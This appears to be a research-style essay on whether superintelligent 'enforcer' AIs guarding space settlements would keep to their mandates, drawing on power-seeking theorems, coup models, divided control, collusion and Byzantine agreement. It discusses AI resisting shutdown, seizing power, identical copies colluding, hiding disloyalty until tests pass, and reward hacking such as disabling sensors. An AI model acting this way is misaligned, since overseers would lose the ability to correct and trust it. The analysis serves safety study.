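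The proposals for resident enforcers limit the mandate but require overwhelming power, so whether an enforcer stays within its mandate depends on its goals. Giving it a narrow goal is not enough to keep it there. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined an agent whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, and which turned the planet and everyone on it into computing resources. An enforcer that wanted only to prevent vacuum decay might likewise close every laboratory and confine every physicist. To stay within its mandate, it would also have to care about how it prevented the decay.

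### How a narrow duty can widen

Suppose a settlement's enforcer has one instruction, to stop anyone there from starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Even if it follows this instruction honestly and has no wish to rule, its authority could grow one step at a time.

The enforcer would probably start by policing rival superintelligences, because one of them could defeat it and then allow anything. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman says that auditing such systems might involve extensive oversight of their training. By then, AI systems would probably run the settlement's hospitals, courts and factories, so the enforcer would be approving the design of nearly everything that made important decisions there.

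The enforcer would also have to protect itself, since anyone planning a catastrophe would want to disable it first. Sabotage would be an easy case to judge, but a newspaper would also weaken the enforcer by publishing the positions of its sensors, and a political party might weaken it by campaigning to replace it. Even if the mandate included a procedure for replacing the enforcer, the enforcer would have to judge whether the party was following that procedure or evading it, while its own future depended on the answer.

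As the settlers' industry grew, the enforcer would have to remain stronger than them. If strength depended only on industrial output, an enforcer ten times as strong as everyone else combined would need ten elevenths of the settlement's output. It could need less if it had better technology, or if the settlers never built anything they could use as a weapon. But a launcher, a mining laser and a large power station could all serve as weapons or supply them, so preventing the settlers from building such things would give the enforcer a say in most industrial planning.

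The stakes would also push an enforcer to act on slight suspicions. Suppose it can't rule out a one in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy 100 billion inhabited systems. The expected loss is a hundred systems, so an enforcer that simply weighed expected harm against benefit would forbid it, along with many other untried experiments. It might also search homes and detain people on evidence that no court would accept.

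If the designers added an instruction to prevent astronomical suffering, the enforcer would have to decide what that meant. Forethought means suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming on Earth. That excludes a single cruel farm, but leaves open what to do about a trillion simulated insects, or a growing workforce of digital minds whose feelings nobody understands. If the enforcer wasn't sure whether such beings could suffer, the same arithmetic would favour intervening. It might end up regulating how people made and employed digital minds, and that could cover most of the economy.

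The settlers might object, but the enforcer could trace every step back to its instructions, much as East India Company officials justified conquests as protection for trade. One reader of Neyman's essay could not believe that an agent would be "in charge of the world, but also really chill".

Drafters could instead give the enforcer a closed list, such as five kinds of machine that nobody may build. Another reader, who had arrived at a similar idea independently, would have a guardian prevent only self-replicating weapons and other powerful AI systems, and thought that general peacekeeping would make its job much harder. A closed list would prevent much of the widening of the enforcer's mandate, although the enforcer would still have to deal with rivals and protect itself. It also could not stop anyone from building a sixth kind of machine that was just as dangerous. Forethought acknowledges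 a trade-off. If the code is too minimal, rogue actors will find ways around its wording, but if it is too expansive and too hard to update, it may prevent moral and social progress.

### The argument that most goals favour power

So far we have assumed that the enforcer has no ambitions of its own. An older argument suggests that capable agents would tend to seek power even if nobody designed them to want it. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 pointed out that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Staying switched on is one example, because an agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it is off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual examples of such aims and notes that many, if not all, can count as kinds of power-seeking.

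Resident enforcers are an unusual case, because their designers would write most of these aims into their duties.

| Aim that helps with most goals | Matching duty in the proposals |
|---|---|
| Staying in operation | Block unauthorised attempts to shut it down |
| Keeping its goals unchanged | Block unauthorised changes to its aims |
| Gaining resources | Earn what it needs in the economy, and stay stronger than the settlement |
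| Becoming more intelligent | Improve itself so that it can safely allow others more capable AI |
| Gaining information | Monitor industry and computing |

An enforcer that secretly wanted power for its own ends would be hard to recognise, because it could behave exactly like a faithful one for a long time.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

Turner and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about agents that act to collect rewards. They consider an environment with finitely many states and ask what an optimal agent would do under different reward functions, which assign a reward to each state. They define a state's power, roughly, as the best reward an agent can expect from there, averaged over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead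 choose between two states and stay in the better one, its starting state has a power of 2/3, and with n states to choose from the power is n/(n + 1).

The proof relies on swapping rewards. Suppose an enforcer can accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or resist, which lets it choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. If the enforcer maximizes its long-run average reward, accepting is best in 6 cases and resisting in 18. Whenever the "off" state has the highest reward, swapping that reward with any of the other three makes resisting best. With 99 other final states, accepting would be best in only 1% of cases.

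This result does not depend on human-like instincts. An agent that lacks greed and vanity may still resist being switched off, because resisting keeps more options open. But the theorem is about keeping options open, and gaining control over people is only one way to do that. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe, and that there are particular symmetries between its options. Its claim that "most" reward functions favour power counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and might pick one of the 6 arrangements in 24 under which the enforcer accepts being switched off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may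 be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

#### Objections to the argument

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because agents can have several goals. Thorstad gives the example that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim is stronger than the second, because very few people who want money or influence want to rule the world. He thinks neither the usual arguments about misaligned AI nor the theorem establishes it.

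He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real tools and a difficult task.

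Part of Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to a resident enforcer. The enforcer wouldn't need to seek the power to disempower a settlement, because its designers would give it that power. It might still have scruples about using the power, and the designers would be relying on those scruples.

Tarsney defends a more limited version of the original argument. He models agents that maximise expected utility, and concludes that power is useful for most of the goals they might have. But many of their options can't be ranked by how much power they give unless one knows the agent's goals, so the result often can't be used to predict what an agent will do. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage would be in that position on arrival.

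### Guards strong enough to take over

Rulers have long faced a similar problem with their armies. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite an estimate that coups caused more than two thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. They model a ruler who needs a general to defeat an outside threat. Let s be the strength of the general's forces and T the strength of the threat, both measured against the ruler's own defences, which count as 1. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the general defeats the outside threat with probability s/(s + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving is worth b, and defeat is worth nothing. Attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

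b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

Rearranging this gives the smallest threat that keeps him loyal:

T* = (s/c) × (s/(s + 1) − b − c)

If T* is negative, he stays loyal without any threat. McMahon and Slantchev use b = 0.25 and c = 0.3 in their graphs, which gives these results:

| General's strength | Chance that a coup succeeds | Smallest threat that keeps him loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None needed |
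| 2 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 91% | 12 |
| 100 | 99% | 147 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | About 1,500 |

A serious threat encourages loyalty because a general who took power would have to face it himself. But a stronger general needs a larger threat to keep him loyal. A general with a thousand times the strength of the ruler's defences stays loyal only if his enemy would defeat him about six times in ten.

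If the ruler in the model knows how large the threat is, she can always prevent a coup, sometimes by giving the general weaker forces than would be best against the threat. An enforcer's designers couldn't weaken it this way if it had to remain stronger than the whole settlement. They also couldn't rely on an outside threat to keep it loyal if no enemy were strong enough to challenge it.

The ruler has a harder choice if only the general knows the size of the threat. If she prepares for a large threat and it turns out to be small, he has the forces for a coup and little to fear after taking power. If she prepares for a small one, he stays loyal but may be too weak to defend her. A superintelligent enforcer would probably know far more than the settlers about which experiments were dangerous. If vacuum decay were impossible, the settlers would have armed the enforcer against a danger that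 didn't exist, and they might not find out.

Paine (2022) adds another kind of disloyalty, in which soldiers fail to defend the ruler against an uprising. An enforcer could betray its mandate this way without taking power for itself, by letting a forbidden probe leave.

#### An agent without personal ambition

The model assumes that every general would like to rule, or more exactly that b + c is less than 1. If b + c is at least 1, the general stays loyal however strong he is. An enforcer that valued ruling no more than serving would have b = 1, so its designers could safely make it even a million times as strong as the settlers.

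But an enforcer without personal ambition might want to rule because ruling would help it do its job. Suppose it would prevent catastrophes slightly more reliably if it governed the settlement, so that it values serving at b = 0.999 and ruling at 1. With overwhelming strength and no outside threat, it would take over unless c, which could represent an aversion to breaking its mandate, was at least 0.001. Designers who couldn't make b exactly 1 would have to make that aversion strong enough to outweigh any improvement the enforcer expected from ruling.

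#### Who guards the guardians?

Another way to keep a guard honest is to appoint a second guard to watch the first, but then somebody has to watch the second. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that this regress need not be infinite. Some devices need no guard, such as those that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates. Ambitious officials may expose corruption to advance their careers, as in his example of a sting operation against people who took bribes. Finally, some people, whom Hurwicz called intervenors, have the power to stop abuses by others and ethical standards that rule out committing any themselves.

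Elections and career incentives would do little to restrain an enforcer stronger than the whole settlement. Voters couldn't remove it unless it agreed to go, and the only higher position it could seek would be ruler. Creating a resident enforcer is an attempt to build one of Hurwicz's intervenors. He thought such people were rare but did exist, and said that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. A society can first watch a candidate for years in less powerful posts, but an enforcer would have its full power over the settlement as soon as it arrived, so its trial period would have to take place before departure.

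### Can designers choose and check an AI's aims?

Designers would have advantages that no ruler has had over a general. They could shape what the agent wanted, run thousands of copies through simulated crises, and reject the design if any copy misused its power.

Another option is to limit what the enforcer remembers. A reader of Neyman's essay pointed out that human investigators who search a house for biological weapons can't forget whatever else they see. An AI investigator could report on the weapons, and its operators could then wipe its memory of everything else. Another reader replied that people would have little reason to believe the searches were only for weapons, and that the authorities would be tempted to use them for other purposes later. This reader added that transparent design might reduce both problems.

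An agent's aims can look right in training and still be slightly wrong. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as agents become more capable and train in more varied environments. That seems plausible for ordinary work, but an enforcer might face its most important decisions after centuries of service, when it could use a star's entire energy output. Designers couldn't reproduce those conditions. They also couldn't safely let it try to take over a real settlement, and a simulated one is a fair test only if the agent can't tell that it is simulated.

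It might not be possible to produce an agent with only a guard's goals. Another reader of Neyman's essay cited emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, a well-behaved night watchman would probably have many values besides guarding, and signatories couldn't trust it to be politically neutral. But those values might include the scruples that Thorstad expects. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether it will be hard to reliably train undesirable tendencies out of an agent.

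### Law-following and treaty-following AI

Designers could also build the agent to obey a legal text. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, which assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their employers want. That duty prevents employers from profiting from harm that others do for them.

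Maas and Olasunkanmi extended the idea to treaties in 2025. *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes their definition of a treaty-following AI, an agent that generally obeys its users but refuses to violate a designated treaty. Before it acts, the agent spends some computing time to decide whether the action would breach the treaty.

A resident enforcer's mandate would be the designated treaty. If the settlement's government asked it to track political dissidents, it would check the treaty, find that this wasn't authorised, and refuse. It would have to apply the same check to its own plans, such as closing the newspaper that had published the positions of its sensors. In the guardianship model, if the enforcer reliably refused in this way, c would be very large for anything the treaty clearly forbade.

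It would help less where the treaty was unclear, because the enforcer that wanted to act would also decide whether it was allowed to. An enforcer could sincerely conclude that publishing the sensors' positions was "preparing a catastrophe" and close the newspaper, believing that it was keeping to its mandate. *Mind The Gap* notes that the treaty-following proposal assumes an AI can make such legal judgements. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats consistent interpretation of ordinary-language laws as an open research problem and calls its own work an initial step. Even if all enforcers interpreted their mandates consistently, they might all do so too broadly.

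*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) studied a simpler task, following the Bluebook, a detailed manual for US legal citations. AI models had done well on bar exams, but had trouble applying the Bluebook's rules in their own writing. The paper concluded that law-following AI was "not yet technologically ready". Models have improved quickly, so this result may already be out of date. But an interstellar enforcer would have to follow its mandate unprompted for centuries, which is still harder than passing an exam on it.

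### Evidence from existing AI systems

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong, but reported no convincing real-world example. It added that a language model might express a wish for power merely because its training data contained similar text. A model's statements about power are therefore weak evidence of how it would act, whether it talks of taking over or, like GPT-4o, refuses to cause harm.

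There is better evidence of a more modest problem, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release. It turned the red brick upright and let go. A third learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cleared the forest in places with fewer trees.

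These agents went wrong without wanting power, and an enforcer could fail in the same way. If its training rewarded it for recording few violations, it might switch off its own sensors. If the reward depended instead on how few violations actually occurred, it might confine the settlers so that they couldn't commit any.

These examples are weak evidence about a superintelligence, though. The studies Thorstad cites for them date from 2017 to 2022, and he notes that many examples of agents learning the wrong goal rely on very simple systems. In his view, none of them comes close to the degree of misalignment that would lead to catastrophe.

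They also don't show how often agents exceed their scope in ordinary use, since a list of failures leaves out the runs without any. Nobody had designed these agents to police a settlement, and developers might do much better with an agent built mainly to keep to a mandate.

Good behaviour would be hard to interpret too. Thorstad accepts that a system that wanted to disempower people would not benefit from revealing its plans. A faithful enforcer and a patient, disloyal one might therefore pass the same tests.

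Even honest test results would fall far short of demonstrating the reliability in Ord's example. If the enforcer made one potentially catastrophic decision a day, its chance of error on each would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. After 10,000 test runs without an error, its designers could be 95% confident only that the chance was below about 3 in 10,000.

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that enforcers would enforce only the narrow code. Tests alone could not provide these guarantees, so designers would need other evidence, such as a proof or a much better understanding of how an agent forms its goals. A proof needs a precise rule, and nobody has one for astronomical suffering, so requiring such guarantees seems to favour a shorter mandate than the one Forethought proposes.

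## Dividing, updating and ending the enforcer's power

If designers can't prove that an enforcer will keep to its mandate, they can try to limit the damage when it doesn't. They could split its power between several agents, build those agents in different ways, let people amend its rules, or have it eventually switch itself off. All of these safeguards can fail, and some weaken others.

### Separate systems to decide, check and act

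In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests dividing the night watchman much as the US Constitution divides the federal government. One system would decide what to do to keep the peace, a second would check that the action was within the night watchman's limits, and a third would carry it out. The reader who doubted that a night watchman could be politically neutral thought a division like this would be necessary.

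Suppose the first system proposes closing the newspaper that published the positions of the enforcer's sensors. It sends its reasons to the second system, which compares them with the mandate and rejects the proposal. The third system, which controls the weapons, does nothing without approval.

This works only if the third system obeys, since the checker has no weapons. Engineers could build weapons that need electronic keys from both other systems, much as two officers have to turn keys to launch a nuclear missile. But the third system would maintain those weapons for centuries and could build new ones without locks, unless another system inspected its workshops.

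The checker also needs its own evidence. If the first system collects all the sensor readings, it can get nearly anything approved by giving the checker a false description, such as calling a newspaper part of a plot. Giving the checker separate sensors solves this but increases surveillance of the settlers.

The two systems will sometimes disagree in an emergency. For example, the first might conclude that a laboratory is hours away from triggering vacuum decay, while the second finds the evidence too weak. Doing nothing by default means that a mistake by the second system could destroy the galaxy, but acting by default makes its check worthless. A sensible compromise would let either system order reversible steps, such as cutting off the laboratory's power for a week, but require both to agree before anyone demolishes the building. Even this gives an overcautious system a lot of power,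 because it could renew the shutdown every week.

Collusion is harder to prevent, but McMahon and Slantchev's model of a ruler and a general suggests when it is most likely. With the payoffs used earlier, a general who faces no outside threat stays loyal if a coup has at most a 55% chance of success. A single enforcer a thousand times as strong as the settlers would almost certainly succeed. If designers divide it into three equal forces and two of them resist a coup by the third, the coup's chance of success falls to one in three, so the third stays loyal.

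Two forces that rebelled together would succeed about two thirds of the time. If they then had to share power equally, each could expect 0.33, minus the 0.3 it loses by rebelling. That leaves 0.03, much less than the 0.25 it gets for serving. But two copies with the same aims needn't share anything, because each gets what it wants whichever of them rules. Each then expects 0.67 − 0.3 = 0.37, so they rebel. Splitting an enforcer into identical copies therefore protects much less than splitting it into agents with different aims. Agents with different aims would also disagree more often.

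Neyman also considers dividing the work by subject. One system would guard against biological threats, another would stop people deploying unsafe AI, and a third would negotiate between countries to prevent war. A biological enforcer would then have no reason to inspect most computers. This division is weak where a danger spans two subjects. If someone used an AI system to design a virus, each enforcer might leave the case to the other, or both might claim it.

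### Rival enforcers that watch each other

Neyman suggests that if the United States and China couldn't agree on one night watchman, each could build its own. The Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one the rest of the world, including China. Neither country would then have to trust the other to police its own side fairly.

He leaves open how they would settle disagreements. For example, the American night watchman might want to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese one wanted to stop the American one from intervening. Two powers that founded a settlement together around another star could face the same deadlock, with nobody to consult within ten light-years. They could appoint a third enforcer to cast the deciding vote, but whoever designed it would decide every close case. They could instead draw lots, as the mixed courts did for their arbitrators.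 If the powers didn't agree on a method in advance, two armed superintelligences would have to bargain or fight, and a fight could do more harm than the violation itself.

One reader of Neyman's essay preferred to give the night watchmen separate jurisdictions. People could move to whichever one suited them, and war would be unlikely because each side would have a night watchman. The reader accepted that some jurisdictions would let dangerous AI systems develop or let probes escape into space, because the arrangement would avoid a worldwide tyranny. This has some appeal on Earth, but moving between stars takes years or decades, and one permissive jurisdiction is enough to cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe.

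Another reader imagined a "Guardian Council", a team of AI systems and human overseers appointed by a coalition of powers. Each power would be tempted to evade the council and seek dominance, so the council would have to watch its own founders constantly. The reader doubted the arrangement would stay stable for long but thought it might lead to something better.

### One design or a hundred?

If every enforcer has the same design, a single bug affects all of them. Forethought describes this as a single point of vulnerability, since the enforcers would have a decisive strategic advantage in every settled system. It suggests using very different designs to enforce the same policy. But more designs make it more likely that at least one has a fatal flaw, and the settlement with that enforcer could then go rogue and destroy everyone within reach.

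Suppose that each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, independently of the others, and that each serves in one region of the galaxy. With n designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

and the chance that all of them are is 0.01ⁿ.

| Number of designs | At least one is flawed | All are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 | 63% | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

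Which column matters depends on whether the harm can spread. If a flawed enforcer would let its region set off vacuum decay, one flaw destroys everything, and using a hundred designs instead of one raises the risk from 1% to 63%. To bring the risk back to 1%, each design could have only about a 0.01% chance of a flaw. That would be difficult, because the project would have about a hundredth of the effort to spend on testing each design.

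If the flaw instead turns the enforcer into a tyrant over its own region, and the region's neighbours can defend themselves, many designs are safer than one. The average loss is 1% of the regions either way, but using a hundred designs practically eliminates the 1% chance, under a single design, that every settlement falls under a tyrant. Whoever chooses has to guess whether enforcers are more dangerous when they do too little or too much. If vacuum decay and anything like it turned out to be physically impossible, the case for many designs would be strong.

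### Several designs in the same settlement

Designers could get some of the benefits of diversity by putting several different enforcers in each settlement. Suppose that each of three enforcers would miss a dangerous experiment 1% of the time, and that any one of them can stop it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only once in a million times. However, if each wrongly stops 1% of harmless experiments, together they stop about 3%. Requiring two of the three to agree before stopping an experiment cuts false alarms to 0.03%, but raises the chance of missing a real danger to 0.03%.

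All of this depends on independence, and separately written programs are often less independent than they seem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program was accepted for the experiment only after it passed 200 tests.

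Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further cases. Six never failed, and the worst was right about 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, although they had never discussed it.

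AI systems seem to have similar difficulties. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

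Neither result shows what superintelligences would do. The language models probably learned from much of the same text, whereas designers could train each enforcer on different material. But the enforcers would all still learn from one civilisation's physics and history. If its physicists had all overlooked a way to trigger vacuum decay, every enforcer might overlook it too.

A small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of having several enforcers. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases that one enforcer misses, the others fail for the same reason. Then at least 0.1% of dangerous experiments get past all three, a thousand times more than if their failures were independent. Adding more enforcers with the same blind spot can't bring the rate below 0.1%. In the earlier example of a settled galaxy, enforcers could miss only one attempt in ten million.

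Putting enforcers of different designs in the same settlement still looks better than putting them in different regions, at least against catastrophes that spread, because one might stop what another misses. But the enforcers would have to be able to restrain each other as well as the settlers, which brings back the problems of deadlock and collusion.

### Amending the rules across a galaxy

The people who write an enforcer's first mandate will make mistakes, so Forethought would let legitimate authorities change it, perhaps by a vote of everyone. Suppose the authorities count the votes at the centre of the Milky Way, 50,000 light-years from the edge. Votes from the edge take 50,000 years to arrive, and the result takes another 50,000 to return. If the centre has to send out the question first, the process takes 150,000 years. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires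 held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A galactic vote would take at least 400,000 times as long.

Few of the original voters would be alive to see the result, and their settlements might have changed greatly. It is also unclear how votes should be allocated. If each person had one vote, a settlement could gain votes by running a few trillion extra digital minds before the count. Giving each settlement one vote instead would let whoever founds the most settlements win, which would encourage the racing that the rules are supposed to prevent.

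A warning about a newly discovered danger wouldn't need a vote, but it would still take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and someone on the far side might make the same discovery before it arrived. The warning would also be dangerous because it would have to tell enforcers roughly how the prohibited machine works, and anyone who intercepted it could try to build one. The senders could encrypt it so that only enforcers could read it, but then the settlers would live under a law they weren't allowed to read, and couldn't tell a real prohibition from an invented one.

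Forethought doesn't expect to need many such warnings, because it thinks scientists will probably have learned which catastrophes are physically possible before anyone leaves the solar system. But people could also change their minds about moral questions, such as which digital minds can suffer, and physics wouldn't settle those beforehand.

#### Updates that arrive in a different order

Even updates made in good faith can conflict. Suppose settlements A and B are 1,000 light-years apart and both have the authority to amend the rules. In the same year, A bans a kind of accelerator and B explicitly permits it. An enforcer near A receives the ban at once and the permission 1,000 years later. An enforcer near B receives them in the opposite order. If enforcers follow the latest update to arrive, the accelerator ends up legal near A and banned near B, which neither settlement wanted.

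The drafters could fix this with a rule that produces the same result whatever order the messages arrive in, for example that a ban always overrides a permission. But then the rules could only become stricter, and one captured settlement could shut down industry across the galaxy by banning things. Alternatively, they could give priority to the update with the later date. Enforcers would then need a way to catch false dates, and they could not treat a rule as settled until every message that might override it had had time to arrive.

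Drafters would also have to decide when an update takes effect. If it applies on arrival, neighbouring settlements follow different rules for as long as the news takes to travel between them. If it applies everywhere on a fixed date, that date has to be far enough ahead for the news to reach the most distant enforcer. A ban on a machine that could destroy the galaxy should probably apply on arrival, since it would make no sense to wait 100,000 years. Fixed dates make more sense for rules about property and trade.

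#### Forged updates and the Byzantine generals

Anyone who wanted to disable an enforcer could send it a false amendment. Even an amendment with a valid signature could be false, because the sender might have stolen the key or corrupted its holder. Computer scientists have studied this kind of difficulty since 1982, when Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the Byzantine generals problem.

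Several generals surround a city and have to agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Some may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan.

With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible if the messages are unsigned. The commander might order one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. When the lieutenants compare orders, the first hears that the second was told to retreat, and can't tell whether the commander or the second lieutenant is lying. With unsigned messages and any number of generals, the loyal ones can succeed only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the lieutenants can show each other their orders and see whether the commander signed two different ones.

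Requiring signatures from several authorities could protect the enforcers in a similar way. Suppose an amendment needs signatures from 67 out of a hundred authorities. Any two groups of 67 have at least 34 members in common, so two contradictory versions can't both be valid unless at least 34 authorities signed both. As long as no more than 33 are corrupt and the rest sign only one version, every enforcer can safely act on a valid amendment as soon as it arrives.

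The authorities still have to agree on what to sign, and distance makes that slow. If up to m authorities might be corrupt, Lamport and colleagues' method for signed messages takes m + 1 rounds. With three possibly corrupt authorities and the farthest 100,000 light-years apart, four rounds could take 400,000 years. The method also assumes a maximum delay, after which the others can treat a missing message as a sign of trouble. The speed of light sets a minimum delay but no maximum, since a transmitter might break or a government might hold a message back.

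The authorities could instead all live in one star system and finish in hours. That is much more practical, but a single government could then take over all of them, or a single disaster could destroy them, and the settlements at the edge wouldn't hear about it for up to 100,000 years.

Even a perfect solution would guarantee only that faithful enforcers end up with the same rules, so if 67 honest authorities sign a foolish amendment, every enforcer will adopt it.

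### How hard should it be to change the rules?

Making rules easier to change helps correct mistakes but also makes sabotage easier. Correcting mistakes and preventing sabotage both become harder over long periods and with many settlements. If an amendment requires every settlement to agree, and each agrees with a probability of 99.9%, it passes 37% of the time with a thousand settlements and about once in 22,000 attempts with ten thousand. If a looser requirement leaves a one in 10,000 chance per century that somebody pushes through a disastrous change, the chance of this happening within a million years is 63%.

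Neyman would require a consensus of the world's major powers to amend or retire the night watchman. He wants to avoid naming those powers, because the United States and China might not matter in a hundred years. Rose Hadshar compared naming them to a treaty, still in force today, that gave significant power to the Vatican. But if the text doesn't name the major powers, it has to define them, perhaps by population or energy use, and governments would have a reason to expand until they met the definition.

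An enforcer also changes how people bargain over amendments. A reader of Neyman's essay pointed out that countries can now go to war as a last resort, and that this shapes what they agree to. If the night watchman bans war, the outcome of negotiations over its future depends heavily on what happens if they fail. Unless the mandate says otherwise, the night watchman keeps enforcing the existing rules, so people who benefit from those rules could refuse every change without risking anything.

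The mandate could make some duties easier to change than others. Enforcers might accept a new ban on a dangerous machine from a fairly small group of authorities, but the ban would lapse unless a larger group confirmed it. Lifting such a ban would take much more agreement. Rules about contracts and taxes matter less to people in other systems, so each settlement could probably amend its own. This would let people correct many mistakes quickly, but it would also tempt governments to describe whatever they wanted to ban as a danger to the galaxy.

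### The lock-in objection

Forethought accepts that launching the enforcers would be a lock-in event, and is glad that no past government could fix its legal code forever. But it argues that the alternatives would lock in more. Filling the universe with hedonium would end diversity, and putting an immensely wise AI in charge of every important decision would end most freedom. An enforcer that leaves settlers to govern themselves may be close to the minimum lock-in that avoids catastrophe. Forethought adds that people should finalise the code only after careful reflection, if at all.

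Neyman also thinks that a night watchman could avoid locking much in, because it would leave nearly all the large questions for later. But handing all military power to a machine would already settle the largest political question, and one of his readers objected that the plan should mostly count as mass disempowerment.

Forethought's comparison is a little too convenient, since both of its alternatives are extreme. A ban on leaving the solar system would also avoid catastrophe while it held, and a government could reverse it. Forethought's argument is stronger when the alternative is having no enforcers. If defenders have the advantage, whatever kind of society the first settlers establish at a star may last indefinitely. Leaving everyone alone would therefore also lock in arrangements, though many different ones instead of one.

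A mostly good mandate could still lock in serious injustice. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to permanent ownership of galaxies, even though its writer puts the future it criticises at the 95th to 99th percentile of how well things might go. This supports keeping the enforcers' first mandate short, so that it contains fewer rules that might later need amending.

### Could an enforcer keep the same goals for a billion years?

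An enforcer's goals might also change without anyone amending them. In human institutions, each generation interprets the founders' wishes a little differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could end this kind of drift. They claim it would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values perfectly, and that institutions built on it could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

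A founder's intentions die with the founder, but an AI system is digital information, which people can store completely and copy exactly. To correct errors when storage devices fail, the system keeps several copies of each bit, compares them regularly and restores any that disagree with the majority. Storing copies in widely separated places protects against fires and other large accidents.

A modest number of copies can make errors very unlikely, even over a billion years. Suppose that an enforcer consists of 10¹⁵ bits, that each stored copy of a bit has a one in a million chance of flipping each year, and that the system repairs errors once a year. With three copies, a bit becomes permanently wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year. The chance of this is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit per year, which still produces about three trillion wrong bits over a billion years. With nine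 copies, at least five must flip in the same year, and the chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years is about one in 8,000. With thirteen copies, the chance of even one wrong bit among 100 billion enforcers over the same period is about one in 6,000.

Processors also make mistakes, including the ones that do the comparing. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* describes a mathematical result that if each basic component errs less often than a fixed threshold, error correction can bring the whole computation's error rate exponentially close to zero with a moderate amount of extra work. Humans have some error correction, but in many areas not nearly enough to reach the threshold. A self-designed AI could reach it whenever it wanted to.

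#### What error correction can't preserve

These calculations assume that copies fail independently and by accident. If an attacker changed seven of the thirteen copies in the same way, the system would treat the other six as errors and "repair" them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that intelligent action and worldwide catastrophes could still interrupt a very stable institution. Intelligent action would be the main danger to a resident enforcer, because it would face intelligent opponents for its whole existence.

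The same software can also behave differently in new circumstances. An enforcer with the same goals it left home with might meet a kind of mind that its designers never imagined. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* makes the related point that the idea of an error becomes unclear for human-like intelligence. A flipped bit is obviously an error, but a surprising judgement about which minds can suffer might be a malfunction, a reasonable application of the original goals or an improvement on them. Comparing thirteen identical copies would not reveal which, because all thirteen would make the same judgement.

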